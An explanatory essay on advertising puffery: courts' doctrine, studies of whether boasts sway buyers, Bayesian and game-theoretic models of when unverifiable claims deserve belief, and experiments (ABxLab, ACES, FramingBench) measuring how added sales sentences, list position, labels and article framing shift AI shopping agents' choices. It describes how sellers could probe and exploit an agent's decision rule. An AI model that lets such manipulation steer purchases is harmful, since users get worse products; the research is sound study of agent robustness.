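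People who believe a slogan may do so because they have used the product. Perry Haan and Cal Berkey found that experience with a product was the most important factor in whether people believed puffery about it. Jerry Olson and Philip Dover came closer to isolating the effect of the claim itself. They overbrewed coffee until it was particularly bitter and told some of their subjects that it had "no bitterness". After drinking it, those subjects were significantly more likely to believe that it was not bitter than people who drank the same coffee without being told this.

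Other results favour the courts. Stern and Callister (2020), in *Exploring Variations of Hyperbole and Puffery in Advertising*, had 597 people each rate one of 20 advertisements. Puffery did no better than plain advertising on liking, perceived quality or intention to buy. Hyperbole scored highest on all three, although people also rated it the most deceptive. That fits poorly with the doctrine, which also protects boasts for being too exaggerated to believe. The study could also easily have missed a small effect of ordinary puffery, since only about 30 people saw each advertisement.

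Sales data can reveal smaller effects. Michael Thomas, a marketing researcher, followed more than 219,000 Airbnb listings as hosts reworded their descriptions of the same property. The University of Missouri's *Why 'charming' matters* (2026) reports that adding words such as "charming", "cozy" or "lovely" raised bookings by roughly 0.2%, or one extra booking for every 500. Adding an objective detail about an amenity or the location, the kind of claim that courts take seriously, had about the same effect. Thomas used ChatGPT to sort the claims by legal standards and checked the results against court cases. Guests' reviews showed no sign of regret. Hosts choose when to edit and may improve other things at the same time, so the study isolates the effect of wording less well than an experiment would, but it measures real purchases.

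Buyers with more at stake may react differently. Washington State University's *Exaggerated claims help online businesses sell faster but for less* (2025) describes a study of more than 2,100 online businesses sold through the marketplace Flippa. Those whose listings contained puffery sold about 12% faster, but for 66% less on average. The researchers suggest that buyers took the language as a sign of a seller in a hurry. Owners of poor businesses may also boast more, in which case the puffery itself may have had little effect on prices. Some phrases counted as puffery, such as "fully automated", are claims a buyer could check by asking who maintains the software.

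The effect of puffery also depends on how much readers think they know. Xu and Wyer, in *Puffery in advertisements*, studied descriptions that sound important but convey almost no information. The University of Illinois, in *Head-scratching ad claims can alienate consumers, study finds*, gives the example of a skin cleanser with "Sebopur Complex". In popular media, such phrases raised product ratings among people who felt they knew less than the intended audience, because they assumed that the phrases meant something to others. People who felt well informed saw the phrases as a trick and rated the product lower. In a professional magazine, the phrases generally raised ratings among both groups.

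These studies use different definitions of puffery, and several of the effects are small. Still, the studies do not support a general rule that people ignore puffery.

### Praise that nobody believes

Puffery could sell even if every buyer dismissed it. *Puffery as Occlusion* (Bao, Dukes and Xiao, 2026) treats puffery as the part of a seller's message that is pure noise. In the model, a buyer wants to learn how well the seller's product and an alternative suit her. Puffery works if, and only if, her attention is limited and she already leans towards the seller's product. It then discourages her from learning the facts that would have changed her mind. With unlimited attention, she would find those facts anyway, and if she leaned towards the alternative, learning less would help the competitor.

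The model describes human buyers, and nobody has tested whether it applies to software. Still, browsing agents often meet both conditions. They can read only so much, and the agents on the copied news site in effect favoured whatever came first, because they tended to stop at the first acceptable option. Suppose the headphone page opens with six paragraphs about immersion, and the battery life, 25 hours with noise cancellation on, is in a note further down. An agent that stops reading before the note will recommend the headphones even if it believes none of the claims about immersion, so telling it to distrust puffery would not help. It would need to look first for the facts that could change its choice.

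*Persuasive Puffery* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2014) offers a rival explanation in which the praise is informative. A seller who talks up one strength gives up the chance to talk up another, so the choice of what to praise can be credible without evidence. It attracts buyers who care about that quality and puts off others. On this account, an agent learns something from a shop that boasts about sound and never mentions comfort, but not from one that praises everything equally. An agent that deleted all puffery before reading would have less to process but would lose this information.

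### Why courts keep the line

Courts need some way to separate puffery from factual claims, because no trial could settle whether a boast like "the most immersive sound" is true. In the pasta case, the Eighth Circuit worried that a company could word a slogan carefully and still face liability because people in a competitor's survey read a meaning into it that nobody intended. It feared that companies would then remove useful claims from their packaging.

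Tushnet would also keep a puffery rule, but on narrower grounds. If a court has no manageable way to decide whether a claim is true, the advertiser arguably shouldn't be liable for it, even if the claim demonstrably sells the product. Neither exaggeration nor having several possible meanings should excuse a claim on its own. If an insurer's advertisement promises savings of a million dollars, nobody expects to save that much, but a substantial number of people may expect to save a significant amount, and a court can find out whether they would.

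This line separates claims a court can test from those it can't. That bears somewhat on credibility, because a seller risks little by exaggerating a claim that no court can test. But a claim that a company defends as puffery can still be true. When Clorox challenged Procter & Gamble's detergent slogan "Compare with your detergent... Whiter is not possible", Procter & Gamble first called it puffery. Browne and colleagues recount that it later dropped that defence for this slogan because it had studies in which its products did produce whiter clothes. A claim also isn't believable just because a court could test it. A battery advertised as lasting 40 hours may run out after 25, even though any laboratory could disprove the claim.

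## How much should an unverifiable claim change a belief?

An agent that cannot check a claim can still estimate how likely the seller would be to make it if it were false. It can then use that estimate to update its belief with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. The line "40-hour battery" is evidence of a 40-hour battery only to the extent that sellers with worse batteries would not write it.

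### Bayes' rule in odds form

Let G mean that the battery is good, in the sense that it really runs for 40 hours in normal use, and let B mean that it does not. Let C mean that the seller makes a certain claim about the battery. P(G) is the probability the agent gives to G before it reads the page, which statisticians call the prior. P(G | C) is the probability it should give to G once it has read the claim. P(C | G) is the probability that a seller with a good battery makes the claim, and P(C | B) is the probability that a seller with a bad one does. Bayes' rule is:

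P(G | C) = P(C | G) × P(G) ÷ P(C)

The same formula holds with B in place of G. Dividing the first by the second removes P(C), the overall frequency of the claim, and leaves the odds form:

P(G | C) ÷ P(B | C) = [P(G) ÷ P(B)] × [P(C | G) ÷ P(C | B)]

The left side is the odds that the battery is good, given the claim. The first bracket is the odds before the claim, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how far the claim should move the belief. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

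Suppose that 30% of headphones at this price have a good battery, so the prior odds are 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or 0.43. (All the percentages in this example are invented.) Suppose also that a shop promises "battery life that will amaze you", and that sellers with good batteries make this claim 80% of the time. Sellers with bad batteries can make it just as often, so the likelihood ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.80, or 1, and the belief stays at 30%. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls this kind of message neutral because it leaves every prior unchanged.

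Now suppose the shop writes "40-hour battery", and sellers with bad batteries make that claim only 10% of the time because they fear regulators and lawsuits. The likelihood ratio is 8, so the odds rise to 3.43 and the belief to 0.77. The precision of the wording affects the result only by deterring some sellers with bad batteries from making the claim.

Praise could even count against a product if sellers of poor products boast more, as owners of poor businesses may have done in the Washington State University study. If sellers with bad batteries promised amazing battery life 90% of the time and sellers with good ones 80%, the promise would slightly lower the belief that the battery is good, to 0.28.

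### Sellers beyond the reach of the law

Some sellers face little risk from American regulators, perhaps because they operate abroad under a name they can abandon next month. Suppose 30% of sellers are in this position, and those with bad batteries claim 40 hours 80% of the time, as often as honest sellers with good batteries do. Among the other 70%, sellers with bad batteries still make the claim only 10% of the time. Overall, sellers with bad batteries make the claim 0.70 × 10% + 0.30 × 80% = 31% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls from 8 to 2.6, and the belief falls from 0.77 to 0.53.

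| Claim and sellers | Bad-battery sellers who make the claim | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague praise | 80% | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Specific claim, all sellers within reach of the law | 10% | 8.0 | 0.77 |
| Specific claim, 30% beyond reach | 31% | 2.6 | 0.53 |
| Specific claim, 90% beyond reach | 73% | 1.1 | 0.32 |

On a marketplace where 90% of sellers are beyond reach, a precise battery figure gives the agent hardly more information than a boast. Most of the drop in belief happens while the share of such sellers is still small. If only 10% are beyond reach, the belief is already down to 0.67, whereas going from 80% to 90% lowers it by just 0.02.

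The calculation should use the share of sellers with bad batteries who are beyond the reach of fines. That share may well be higher than the share among all sellers, because sellers who plan to lie have more reason to operate where nobody can fine them. If half of the sellers with bad batteries are beyond reach, the claim supports a belief of 0.43.

### Three pages and one seller

Agents often treat agreement between pages as confirmation. Suppose three shops sell the same headphones, all advertise 40 hours, and each claim has the ratio of 2.6 from the mixed market. If the shops decide independently what to write, the agent can multiply the ratios, which gives about 17 and raises the belief to 0.88.

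The shops' claims are independent if, given the battery's quality, what one shop writes does not change the probability of what the others write. If one seller runs all three pages and pastes the same line into each, the second and third pages are certain to repeat the first page's claim, whether the battery is good or bad. Each repetition therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the belief stays at 0.53.

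An agent usually does not know whether different pages have the same author. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that one author wrote all three pages. The three matching claims should then raise its belief in the battery to 0.62, which is closer to the 0.53 justified by a single author than to the 0.88 justified by three independent ones. This is because matching claims are also evidence of a common author, and they raise the probability of one from 50% to 72%. Claims can match in this way without any intent to deceive, because shops often copy the manufacturer's description. A seller who wants to deceive can also add pages at almost no cost. Researchers have tested language models with fabricated sources.

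### Talk that costs nothing

The percentages in the example stand for sellers' decisions, and economists have studied what drives them. Their simplest case is cheap talk, a message that costs nothing to send and nobody can verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much such a message can convey when only the sender knows the truth and the receiver has to act on the message. The sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in. The receiver does better on average when the two sides' interests are closer.

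In a standard version of the model, a quality score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and a reviewer wants readers to believe the score is 5 points higher than it is. The reviewer can credibly send at most three different messages, which amount to "below 13", "between 13 and 47" and "above 47". High praise has to cover the widest range because the reviewer is always tempted to exaggerate. If the reviewer wants to add 25 points or more, no message conveys any information about quality.

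A shop that earns money on every sale wants readers to think as highly as possible of its headphones, whatever their quality, so it shares no interest with readers in judging overall quality accurately. Praise is free, so good and bad sellers would offer the same praise. In the economic argument, a rational buyer therefore ignores it because it is no evidence of quality. The puffery doctrine also treats such praise as worthless, but it does so by assuming that consumers ignore it.

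Chakraborty and Harbaugh dispute how widely this applies, because a shop also reveals something by choosing what to praise. In their example, a product has two qualities, here called sound and comfort. It scores 3 on one and 1 on the other, but buyers do not know which is which. Half of the buyers give sound three times the weight of comfort, and the other half do the reverse. The price is 10. Without advertising, every buyer expects a score of 2 on each quality and values the product, net of the price, at 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 − 10 = −2. Because tastes also vary randomly, 12% of them still buy it.

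If the shop praises the sound and buyers believe sound is the product's strength, the value to those who care most about sound rises to 0, and half of them buy. For those who care most about comfort, it falls to −4, and about 2% buy. On average 26% buy, more than twice as many as before. The shop would have gained as much by praising the comfort, so it has no reason to lie about which is better.

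This is compatible with Bayes' rule, because the praise has a likelihood ratio of 1 on whether the headphones are good overall and a high ratio on whether their sound is better than their comfort. Chakraborty and Harbaugh's *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* shows more generally that an expert who always wants the same outcome can still make credible comparative statements. A restaurant that advertises the world's best hot dogs may convince nobody that they are the best, but it does suggest that they are better than its hamburgers. An agent should therefore count "the most immersive sound you will ever hear" slightly in the headphones' favour if its user cares about sound, and slightly against them if its user wants comfort.

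Even praise for both qualities can be credible in the model, but only if it is moderate. A beer maker with the slogan "tastes great, less filling" can persuade buyers that taste and lightness are both somewhat above average, but not that either is exceptional. The model also always has an equilibrium (a stable pattern of behaviour) in which buyers ignore the praise and sellers have no reason to make it informative.

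A more serious difficulty for agents is that the shop may know what the buyer wants. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that, in their main model, puffery influences buyers if and only if the buyers' preferences are private. A shop that knows a customer cares about comfort will praise comfort, and a customer who realises this will ignore the praise. Agents often send their user's requirements to the seller in a search query, and the tool servers that Pouryousef and colleagues surveyed returned different ads when the query expressed an intention to buy. An agent would learn more from a page written for all customers than from a description generated in reply to "comfortable headphones for long flights".

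Sellers may also use costless claims to influence which qualities buyers care about. Lee (2025), in *Communicating Attribute Importance Under Competition*, finds that competition can make such claims credible. None of these results shows that costless praise is informative about overall quality when it comes from a shop that sells one product and wants only to sell it.

### Costs that fall on bad sellers

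A claim about overall quality becomes credible when making it, or doing something to support it, costs a bad seller more than a good one. Fines are one such cost, and sellers can take on others voluntarily. The smoke ball company's £1,000 deposit was a signal of this kind because the company was more likely to lose the money if the device did not work.

In 1974 Phillip Nelson argued that advertising can signal quality even when it contains no facts. Suppose a coffee company spends $1 million on a campaign that attracts 50,000 new customers, and earns $10 each time one of them buys. If the coffee is bad, they buy once and the company loses $500,000. If it is good and they buy four times, the company takes in $2 million. Customers who see an expensive campaign can infer that the company expects them to come back. Nelson, who had earlier distinguished search goods from experience goods, thought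 this indirect information mattered most for experience goods.

In Nelson's argument, the signal is how much the seller spends. An agent seldom knows that amount, and the text it reads costs almost nothing to publish. A "Sponsored" label does show that somebody paid, so on Nelson's reasoning it might count slightly in favour of a product that people buy often. It would count for much less with $150 headphones, since a seller may recover the fee from a single purchase and most customers will not buy again for years.

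Reputation works in a similar way. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) describes reputations and brand names as private devices that give companies a reason to keep their promises when no outside authority enforces them. The owner of a well-known brand loses future sales if its battery figures turn out to be false, while a seller who can open a new shop under another name loses very little. The same claim can therefore deserve more belief when it comes from the well-known brand. This incentive also depends on buyers remembering bad purchases, and an agent that keeps no record of past purchases cannot avoid a company that disappointed its user.

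A guarantee commits a seller to pay if a particular claim is false. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) compares statements that someone can easily verify after the sale, such as the weight of a diamond, with statements like "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which are hard to verify because "best" has no definite meaning. A seller can guarantee the first kind. In Grossman's model, if a seller could guarantee such a statement at no cost but doesn't, buyers treat the statement as if the seller had said nothing.

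A claim that the agent can't check during its task should count for more if someone can check it later and make the seller pay. Suppose 5% of good headphones and 40% of bad ones break within two years. A promise to refund the full $150 then costs the seller an average of $7.50 per good pair and $60 per bad pair. Rather than explain every past loss, a lawyer can do something similar by charging $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss.

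In Grossman's model, sellers of every quality end up offering full warranties, so a generous warranty does not signal a better product, contrary to the usual idea. Buyers no longer need to know the quality because they are equally well off whether or not the product breaks. By the same logic, an agent could give less weight to uncertainty about the headphones' battery figure if a dependable shop will refund the user when the battery falls short. The same guarantee from a shop that cannot be found after the sale does not justify this, because the user could not claim the refund.

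### What silence reveals

If a claim is evidence, its absence is evidence too. In the market where every seller fears the law, 20% of sellers with good batteries give no battery figure, compared with 90% of sellers with bad ones. A missing figure therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.22 and lowers the belief that the battery is good from 0.30 to 0.09. Where 90% of sellers are beyond the law's reach, it lowers the belief only to 0.24, because most sellers with bad batteries would have lied instead.

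Grossman applies this reasoning to a seller of boxed apples who may keep quiet but may not lie. A box can hold up to 100 apples. If the seller says only that it holds at least six, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the label gives no number, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller foresees this and states the true number, even if the seller is a monopolist.

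Milgrom reaches the same result with a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal but not misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best reply is to withhold nothing. As Milgrom points out, this extreme suspicion depends on the strong assumption that the buyer can tell when the salesman is concealing something.

An agent on a shop page usually cannot tell why a figure is missing. The shop may never have measured battery life with noise cancellation on, or may not have thought buyers would want the figure. The figure may also be on the page but outside the part that the software passed to the model. An agent that treated every gap as bad news would penalize small shops with short descriptions, so it should first check that it has seen the whole page, then consider whether sellers of such products normally publish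 the figure. Nearly every headphone maker gives a battery life, so leaving it out is some reason for doubt. A missing measurement of immersion tells the agent little, because few makers publish one.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts, which is closer to an agent's position. The salesman reports the most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that the unreported ones are no better than the worst reported one. This works only if the facts are comparable, as five independent test scores would be. If a page quotes scores of 9, 8.5 and 8 out of ten from a set of five, the agent should assume that the other two were 8 or lower.

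### Penalties and the lies that survive them

According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most theories of direct communication assume either that people can say anything without penalty or that they can withhold information but not lie. Neither assumption fits a shop's battery figure, because the shop can lie but may be penalized for it. Rhodes and Wilson (2017) model this case in *False Advertising*, where a single seller knows whether its product is of high or low quality and chooses a price and a claim. Buyers know the penalty for lying and decide what to believe. A seller with a high-quality product always claims high quality, while one with a low-quality product weighs the penalty against what it would gain by being believed.

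How strongly a fine deters a seller depends on the expected penalty, which is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A $1 million fine that a seller has a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying deters no more than a $1,000 fine the seller is sure to pay. For a seller beyond the reach of the law, the expected penalty is close to zero.

To calculate exact figures from the model, we keep the prior of 0.30 and assume that production costs nothing. We also assume that each buyer values a bad product at between $0 and $100, depending on taste, and a good one at $100 more.

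- An honest seller of a bad product charges $50, sells to half of the potential buyers and earns $25 per potential buyer.
- A seller whom buyers consider average charges $65, sells to 65% of them and earns about $42.
- A seller whom buyers fully believe to be good charges $100, sells to everyone and earns $100.

If the expected penalty is below about $17 per potential buyer, lying is profitable even when buyers give the claim no weight, so every bad seller lies and the belief stays at 0.30. Above $75, lying is never profitable, so buyers can believe the claim completely. Between those amounts, just enough bad sellers lie to make lying and honesty equally profitable. With a penalty of about $31, 43% of bad sellers make the false claim, and reading it raises the belief to 0.50.

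Stiffer penalties therefore reduce the number of lies but make the remaining ones more persuasive. Rhodes and Wilson credit the basic idea to Nelson, who observed in 1974 that deception requires "somebody ready to be misled by the statement" and suggested that moderate regulation could leave more people open to deception by making advertising more credible. For example, a buyer who knows that regulators punish most false battery figures has good reason to believe the next figure they see, even though it may be false.

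Lawmakers may also have good reasons to leave some lies unpunished. Rhodes and Wilson show that when buyers doubt a monopolist's claims, it has to lower its price. In one of their examples, where half of products are good, buyers do best under a penalty that leaves half of bad sellers lying. They are then 30% better off than if nobody lied, although a claim of high quality is true only two times in three. But where bad products are particularly damaging or unsafe, the best penalty usually eliminates false claims. In another model, from *Regulating Product Communication*, low fines are always worse than none, and high fines help only if honest disclosure is fairly cheap. An agent cannot assume that regulators have set penalties high enough to make claims believable, or that they should.

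Actual fines can be small compared with the gain. Rhodes and Wilson report that the maker of the painkiller Nurofen sold four products for specific kinds of pain at twice the price of its normal one, although they were effectively identical. By one set of estimates this brought in 45 million Australian dollars, while the fine was 6 million.

### What happens when agents reward specific claims

The legal distinction between puffery and objective claims can help an agent estimate how often bad sellers make a claim. A seller who falsely writes "40 hours" of battery life risks a fine, while one who writes "amazing battery life" does not. But the "40 hours" claim deserves more belief only in proportion to that risk. If an agent gives more weight to numbers, test results and named standards without considering who could punish a false claim, any seller can gain its trust by including them.

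Sellers would respond to a fixed rule by making more false claims. Suppose agents in every market give a specific claim a 0.77 probability of being true, the figure from the market where every seller fears the law. In the penalty model with the dollar values above, a bad seller who makes the claim can then charge about $89 and earns about $54 more per potential buyer than an honest one. That gain exceeds the expected penalty, which is still about $31, so every bad seller makes the claim. It is then true only 30% of the time, although the agents still give it a probability of 0.77.

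In the model, lying is kept in check because human buyers who kept being disappointed would eventually become more suspicious. An agent with a fixed rule isn't corrected this way unless someone compares its past beliefs with how the products turned out. One shopper with a bad rule would hardly affect what sellers write, but an agent that shops for millions of people applies the same rule to all of their purchases, and a seller can discover the rule by editing a product page and watching which version the agent recommends.

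## How far do sales techniques move AI agents' choices?

Researchers have tested sales techniques on AI agents much as a seller might, by changing one thing on a product page and counting how often the agent's choice changes. The effects are often large. It is harder to tell how many of the changed choices are mistakes, because some of the details researchers change, such as a customer rating or a bestseller badge, would be worth knowing if they were true.

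### One extra sentence on a product page

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces ABxLab, software that alters web pages before an agent reads them. In a realistic test shop, the agent had two tabs open, each showing a product from the same category, and was told to add the best one to the cart. The products' prices differed by at most 50% and their approval ratings by at most ten percentage points. In a third of the trials the researchers added nothing, and in the rest they added one sentence under the title of one product.

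They used ten such sentences, some of which closely resemble lines on the headphone page. One said that leading experts highly recommended the product, another that more than 50,000 customers had bought it, and a third that it was available only for the next hour. The others included a claim that Wirecutter, a product-testing site, had made it a top pick, an offer of a free second item, and a warning that the product could not be returned. The researchers then repeated the trials with products that had equal ratings, and again with both ratings and prices equal. They ran more than 80,000 trials in total on 17 models from 2024 and 2025.

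This table shows how much each feature changed the probability of choosing a product, in percentage points, for six of the models and a group of people.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Added sentence | Added sentence, ratings and prices equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.2 | 32.4 | 30.0 | 57.2 |
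| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | – |

Most models relied mainly on ratings. When ratings were equal, they usually relied on price, and GPT-5's preference for the cheaper product rose from 24.5 points to 75.5. The added sentence had its largest effect when ratings and prices were both equal. A seller therefore gains most from such a sentence when its closest competitors offer a similar product at a similar price, which is likely among headphones that all cost less than $150 and run for at least 30 hours.

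The agents also seemed to respond more to which product was cheaper than to how much cheaper it was. Once the price difference was clear, a larger difference had only a modest further effect.

The wording mattered a good deal. The Wirecutter sentence had the largest effect in every round, followed by the offer of a free second item and "This product is a best seller!" When ratings and prices were equal, all ten sentences significantly shifted the average choice.

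Other experiments found similar effects for popularity but not for scarcity. In *Bias Beware*, Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025) gave older models a list of ten invented products and asked for recommendations. Another model added a sales technique to one product's description and paraphrased the other nine so that the target would not stand out. In the test with cameras, a claim of popularity led Claude 3.7 to recommend eight of the ten significantly more often, by 22 percentage points on average. A claim of exclusivity led it to recommend all ten less often, by 45 points on average. Claims of scarcity also tended to reduce recommendations. In a thesis at Brown University, Samantha Shulman tested shopping agents built on OpenAI's Operator and found that scarcity banners mostly did not affect their choices, although signs of popularity could lead them to pick a more expensive product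 with the same rating.

"Only a few left" might therefore fail to increase the headphone shop's sales to some agents, or even reduce them. But these experiments used open-ended requests. Filandrianos and colleagues left out conditions such as "under $200" because, in preliminary trials, the models sorted by the condition and ignored most other features.

### Are agents more easily swayed than people?

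Cherep and colleagues had 30 people each make 50 choices between the same pairs of products, and concluded that agents were more susceptible than people on every dimension measured. That holds for the average effect of order, rating, price and added sentence, which was about 7 points for people, 13 for the least sensitive model and 31 for Claude Sonnet 4. But this average combines responses to persuasion with attention to price and ratings, which most users would want from an agent.

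The comparison is much closer for the added sentences alone, where nine of the 17 models moved less than the people did. The effects of 50 points or more come from the trials with equal ratings and prices. Those trials had no human participants, so nobody knows whether people would have responded as strongly.

The participants may also be a poor standard for good shopping. Their preferences for the cheaper and the better-rated product were too small to distinguish from chance, perhaps because they were not spending their own money. Ratings do have some effect on real purchases. Cherep and colleagues cite a field experiment at the furniture retailer Wayfair in which an extra half star raised sales by about 5%.

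A second study tested agents and people in a game where the researchers knew what each choice was worth. Manuel Cherep, Pattie Maes and Nikhil Singh published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), and Dolan (2026) describes it in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*. A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that steers people without removing any options. The two studies share a lead author but used different tasks and partly different models. The game study came first, and Cherep and colleagues say the ABxLab result replicates the sensitivity they found in the game.

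Players see a grid that represents baskets of hidden prizes. They can spend points to uncover prizes before choosing a basket, so a good player has to decide when uncovering another prize is no longer worth the points. The researchers turned the grid into text and gave it to 14 models, which ranged from GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5 family and included several versions of Claude and Gemini. Each model played roughly 300 to 340 times for each type of nudge.

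When the game started with one basket already selected, people kept it about 88% of the time and several models 99% to 100%. When the researchers made it cheaper to uncover prizes that pointed towards a poor choice, people followed this misleading cue 57% of the time and most of the models 83% to 100%. People accepted a randomly suggested basket 35% of the time if the suggestion came early, and many models accepted it much more often. But when the suggestion came late, some models accepted it less often than people did, at 7% to 13% compared with 25%. The models' behaviour depended more than people's on when the suggestion arrived, which had no bearing on its quality.

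Some models picked a basket without uncovering anything, while others wasted points uncovering entire rows. They could still get decent scores if the nudge favoured a good basket. A shopping test that counts only good purchases could miss the same weakness, because an agent that believes every bestseller badge will do well wherever the badges are accurate.

Agents appear less influenced than people by a product's position in a list. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five models with field data on human shoppers. The agents searched more extensively, and a low position reduced their chance of inspecting a product less than it did for people. Unlike people, they were least likely to inspect products in the middle of the list.

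### Position and the "Sponsored" label

The order in which an agent views products can affect its choice even when it has seen them all. In ABxLab, GPT-4.1 Nano nearly always bought the product on the first page it viewed. When ratings and prices were equal, most models instead favoured the product on the second page, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so by 47 points.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, studied this with ACES, a simulated shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. An agent sees a picture of the page and chooses a product for "a typical person". The researchers generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight categories, including toothpaste and washing machines. They shuffled the products, varied the prices, ratings and number of reviews, and attached the labels "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and "Only X Remaining" at random. This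 let them estimate how much each feature contributed to the choice.

The models in this version of the study were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The estimates imply that if all eight products were identical, GPT-4.1 would choose the top-left one 37% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. All three models favoured the top row, but Claude favoured the middle two columns while Gemini favoured the right. If a product's column indicated its quality, the models should have favoured the same one. Strong position effects remained when the agents received a plain list of product data instead of a page.

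The "Sponsored" label made the ACES agents less likely to choose a product, and "Overall Pick", the shop's own endorsement, made them more likely to. Nelson's theory of advertising, in which paying for an advertisement can be a sign of quality, would suggest the opposite effect for the "Sponsored" label. The flight-booking models that Wu and colleagues tested usually recommended the sponsored flight, but the company that deployed them had encouraged this, while the ACES agents had no such instruction.

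An agent has some reason to give less weight to a paid placement, since the seller bought the position instead of earning it, but less reason to think the product itself is worse. If agents penalize every product honestly labeled as sponsored, sellers gain by leaving the label off. Explicit labels were already rare in the tool replies that Pouryousef and colleagues examined.

### The same facts in different words

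Agents often compare products by reading articles other people have written about them. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* introduces FramingBench, a test of whether the way such an article presents products changes which one a model recommends. The researchers applied 19 techniques from communication and advertising research to articles in ten product areas, without changing the product specifications. All seven models, including GPT-5.4 and a version of Claude Sonnet, changed their rankings.

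The strongest technique put the promoted product first in 76% of cases, compared with the 20% expected by chance if an article compared five equally good products. Standard defences against prompt injection were largely ineffective, as would be expected if the articles contain no instructions for a defence to detect.

A seller who can change only its own description has less influence. In ACES, Allouah and colleagues gave a seller's AI agent data on competitors' sales and let it rewrite one product description. A single rewrite significantly raised the product's market share in 25% of the experiments. The average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping model. The writer of a comparison article also describes every competing product, which may partly explain the large effect in FramingBench.

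### When is responding to a cue a mistake?

A bestseller badge can be informative, so responding to it is not necessarily a bias, though Cherep and colleagues call the responses in ABxLab biases. If the badge is accurate, many people chose the product, and some of them may have known things that the agent does not. The researchers assigned the badge at random, so it wasn't evidence of quality in the experiment, but the agent had no way of knowing that.

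Even weak evidence can decide a choice between two otherwise equal products. Suppose, using invented figures, that 40% of the better products in a market carry a bestseller badge, compared with 36% of the worse ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.11, so when one of the two products has a badge, the probability that it is the better one rises from 0.50 to about 0.53. An agent that always picks the product it thinks more likely to be better will now choose the one with the badge every time, even though its belief has barely changed.

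The largest effects in ABxLab, from the trials with equal ratings and prices, therefore cannot show that agents believed the sentences too strongly. The first round is more informative because in it an agent might have to give up a lower price or a better rating to follow the sentence. Claude Sonnet 4's choices still shifted by 37 points, and GPT-5's by only 13. A more exact test would raise the price of the praised product until the agent stopped preferring it, which would measure how much money the sentence was worth to the agent.

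The ten sentences also differ in how much they should matter. A free second item halves the price of each one, and free shipping saves money. A ban on returns is a real drawback for a buyer who may not like the product, so an agent would be wrong to ignore it. A Wirecutter recommendation, if genuine, gives the opinion of people who test products, whereas "limited edition" reveals very little about quality. The overall figure for added sentences averages all ten, so it doesn't measure gullibility.

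Ratings raise a similar difficulty, because an agent can be right to prefer a higher rating and still rely on it far too heavily. In one ABxLab trial, an agent compared two pairs of headphones and noted that one had a 70% rating from two reviews, which is weak evidence. Cherep and colleagues also cite research showing that customer ratings often correlate poorly with objective measures of quality.

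Part of the problem is that an agent can infer very little from "best" about what the user wants. For six models, the researchers added a line about the user's preferences. When the line said that the user did not trust expert recommendations, those recommendations had almost no effect. When it said that the user valued them highly, the agents followed them almost every time and paid little attention to price or rating. Without such a line, it is hard to say how much weight the agents should have given an expert's opinion.

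Some experiments in ACES avoid most of these difficulties. All the products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or had a slightly higher rating, so choosing any other was a mistake, whatever the user wanted. GPT-4.1 missed a slightly cheaper product about 9% of the time. When the only difference was an extra 0.1 stars, Claude Sonnet 4 missed the better-rated product in 29% of trials and GPT-4o in 72%. These errors would do a user little harm, but they show that agents can overlook a plain advantage even when no sales text promotes another product.

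The PNAS game also separates information from presentation, at least where the researchers suggested a basket at random. The position tests do too, because the researchers shuffled the products. But a real shop may put its most relevant products first, and an agent could have learned to expect that.

FramingBench comes close, because it holds the specifications constant, but an article can also contain a reviewer's opinion. An independent reviewer's enthusiasm for a pair of headphones is some evidence about how they sound, so it may be sensible for a model to change its ranking when the reviewer's opinion changes. That reason doesn't apply when only the style or order of the article changes.

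### What newer models have changed

Newer models weigh sales phrases against other evidence better than some older ones, but the phrases still decide close choices. In the first round of ABxLab, an added sentence had an effect of 30 points on GPT-4.1 and 13 on GPT-5. When ratings and prices were equal, the effects were 57 and 53 points. GPT-5 also showed no significant preference for either page in that round.

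More reasoning also helped in the PNAS game. Models that used extra computation before choosing behaved more like people and were less likely to follow unhelpful nudges. The researchers estimated that running agents this way could cost 30 to 100 times as much as using standard models, which would be hard to justify for routine purchases.

In ACES, the models first tested in August 2025 already made fewer simple errors than their predecessors. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had missed the cheaper product more than 63% of the time when it cost 1% less than otherwise identical ones. By December the study covered newer models, and a poster by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, also titled *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, names Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. Agents still penalized sponsored products and rewarded the shop's endorsement, and the effect of a product's position still varied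 by model.

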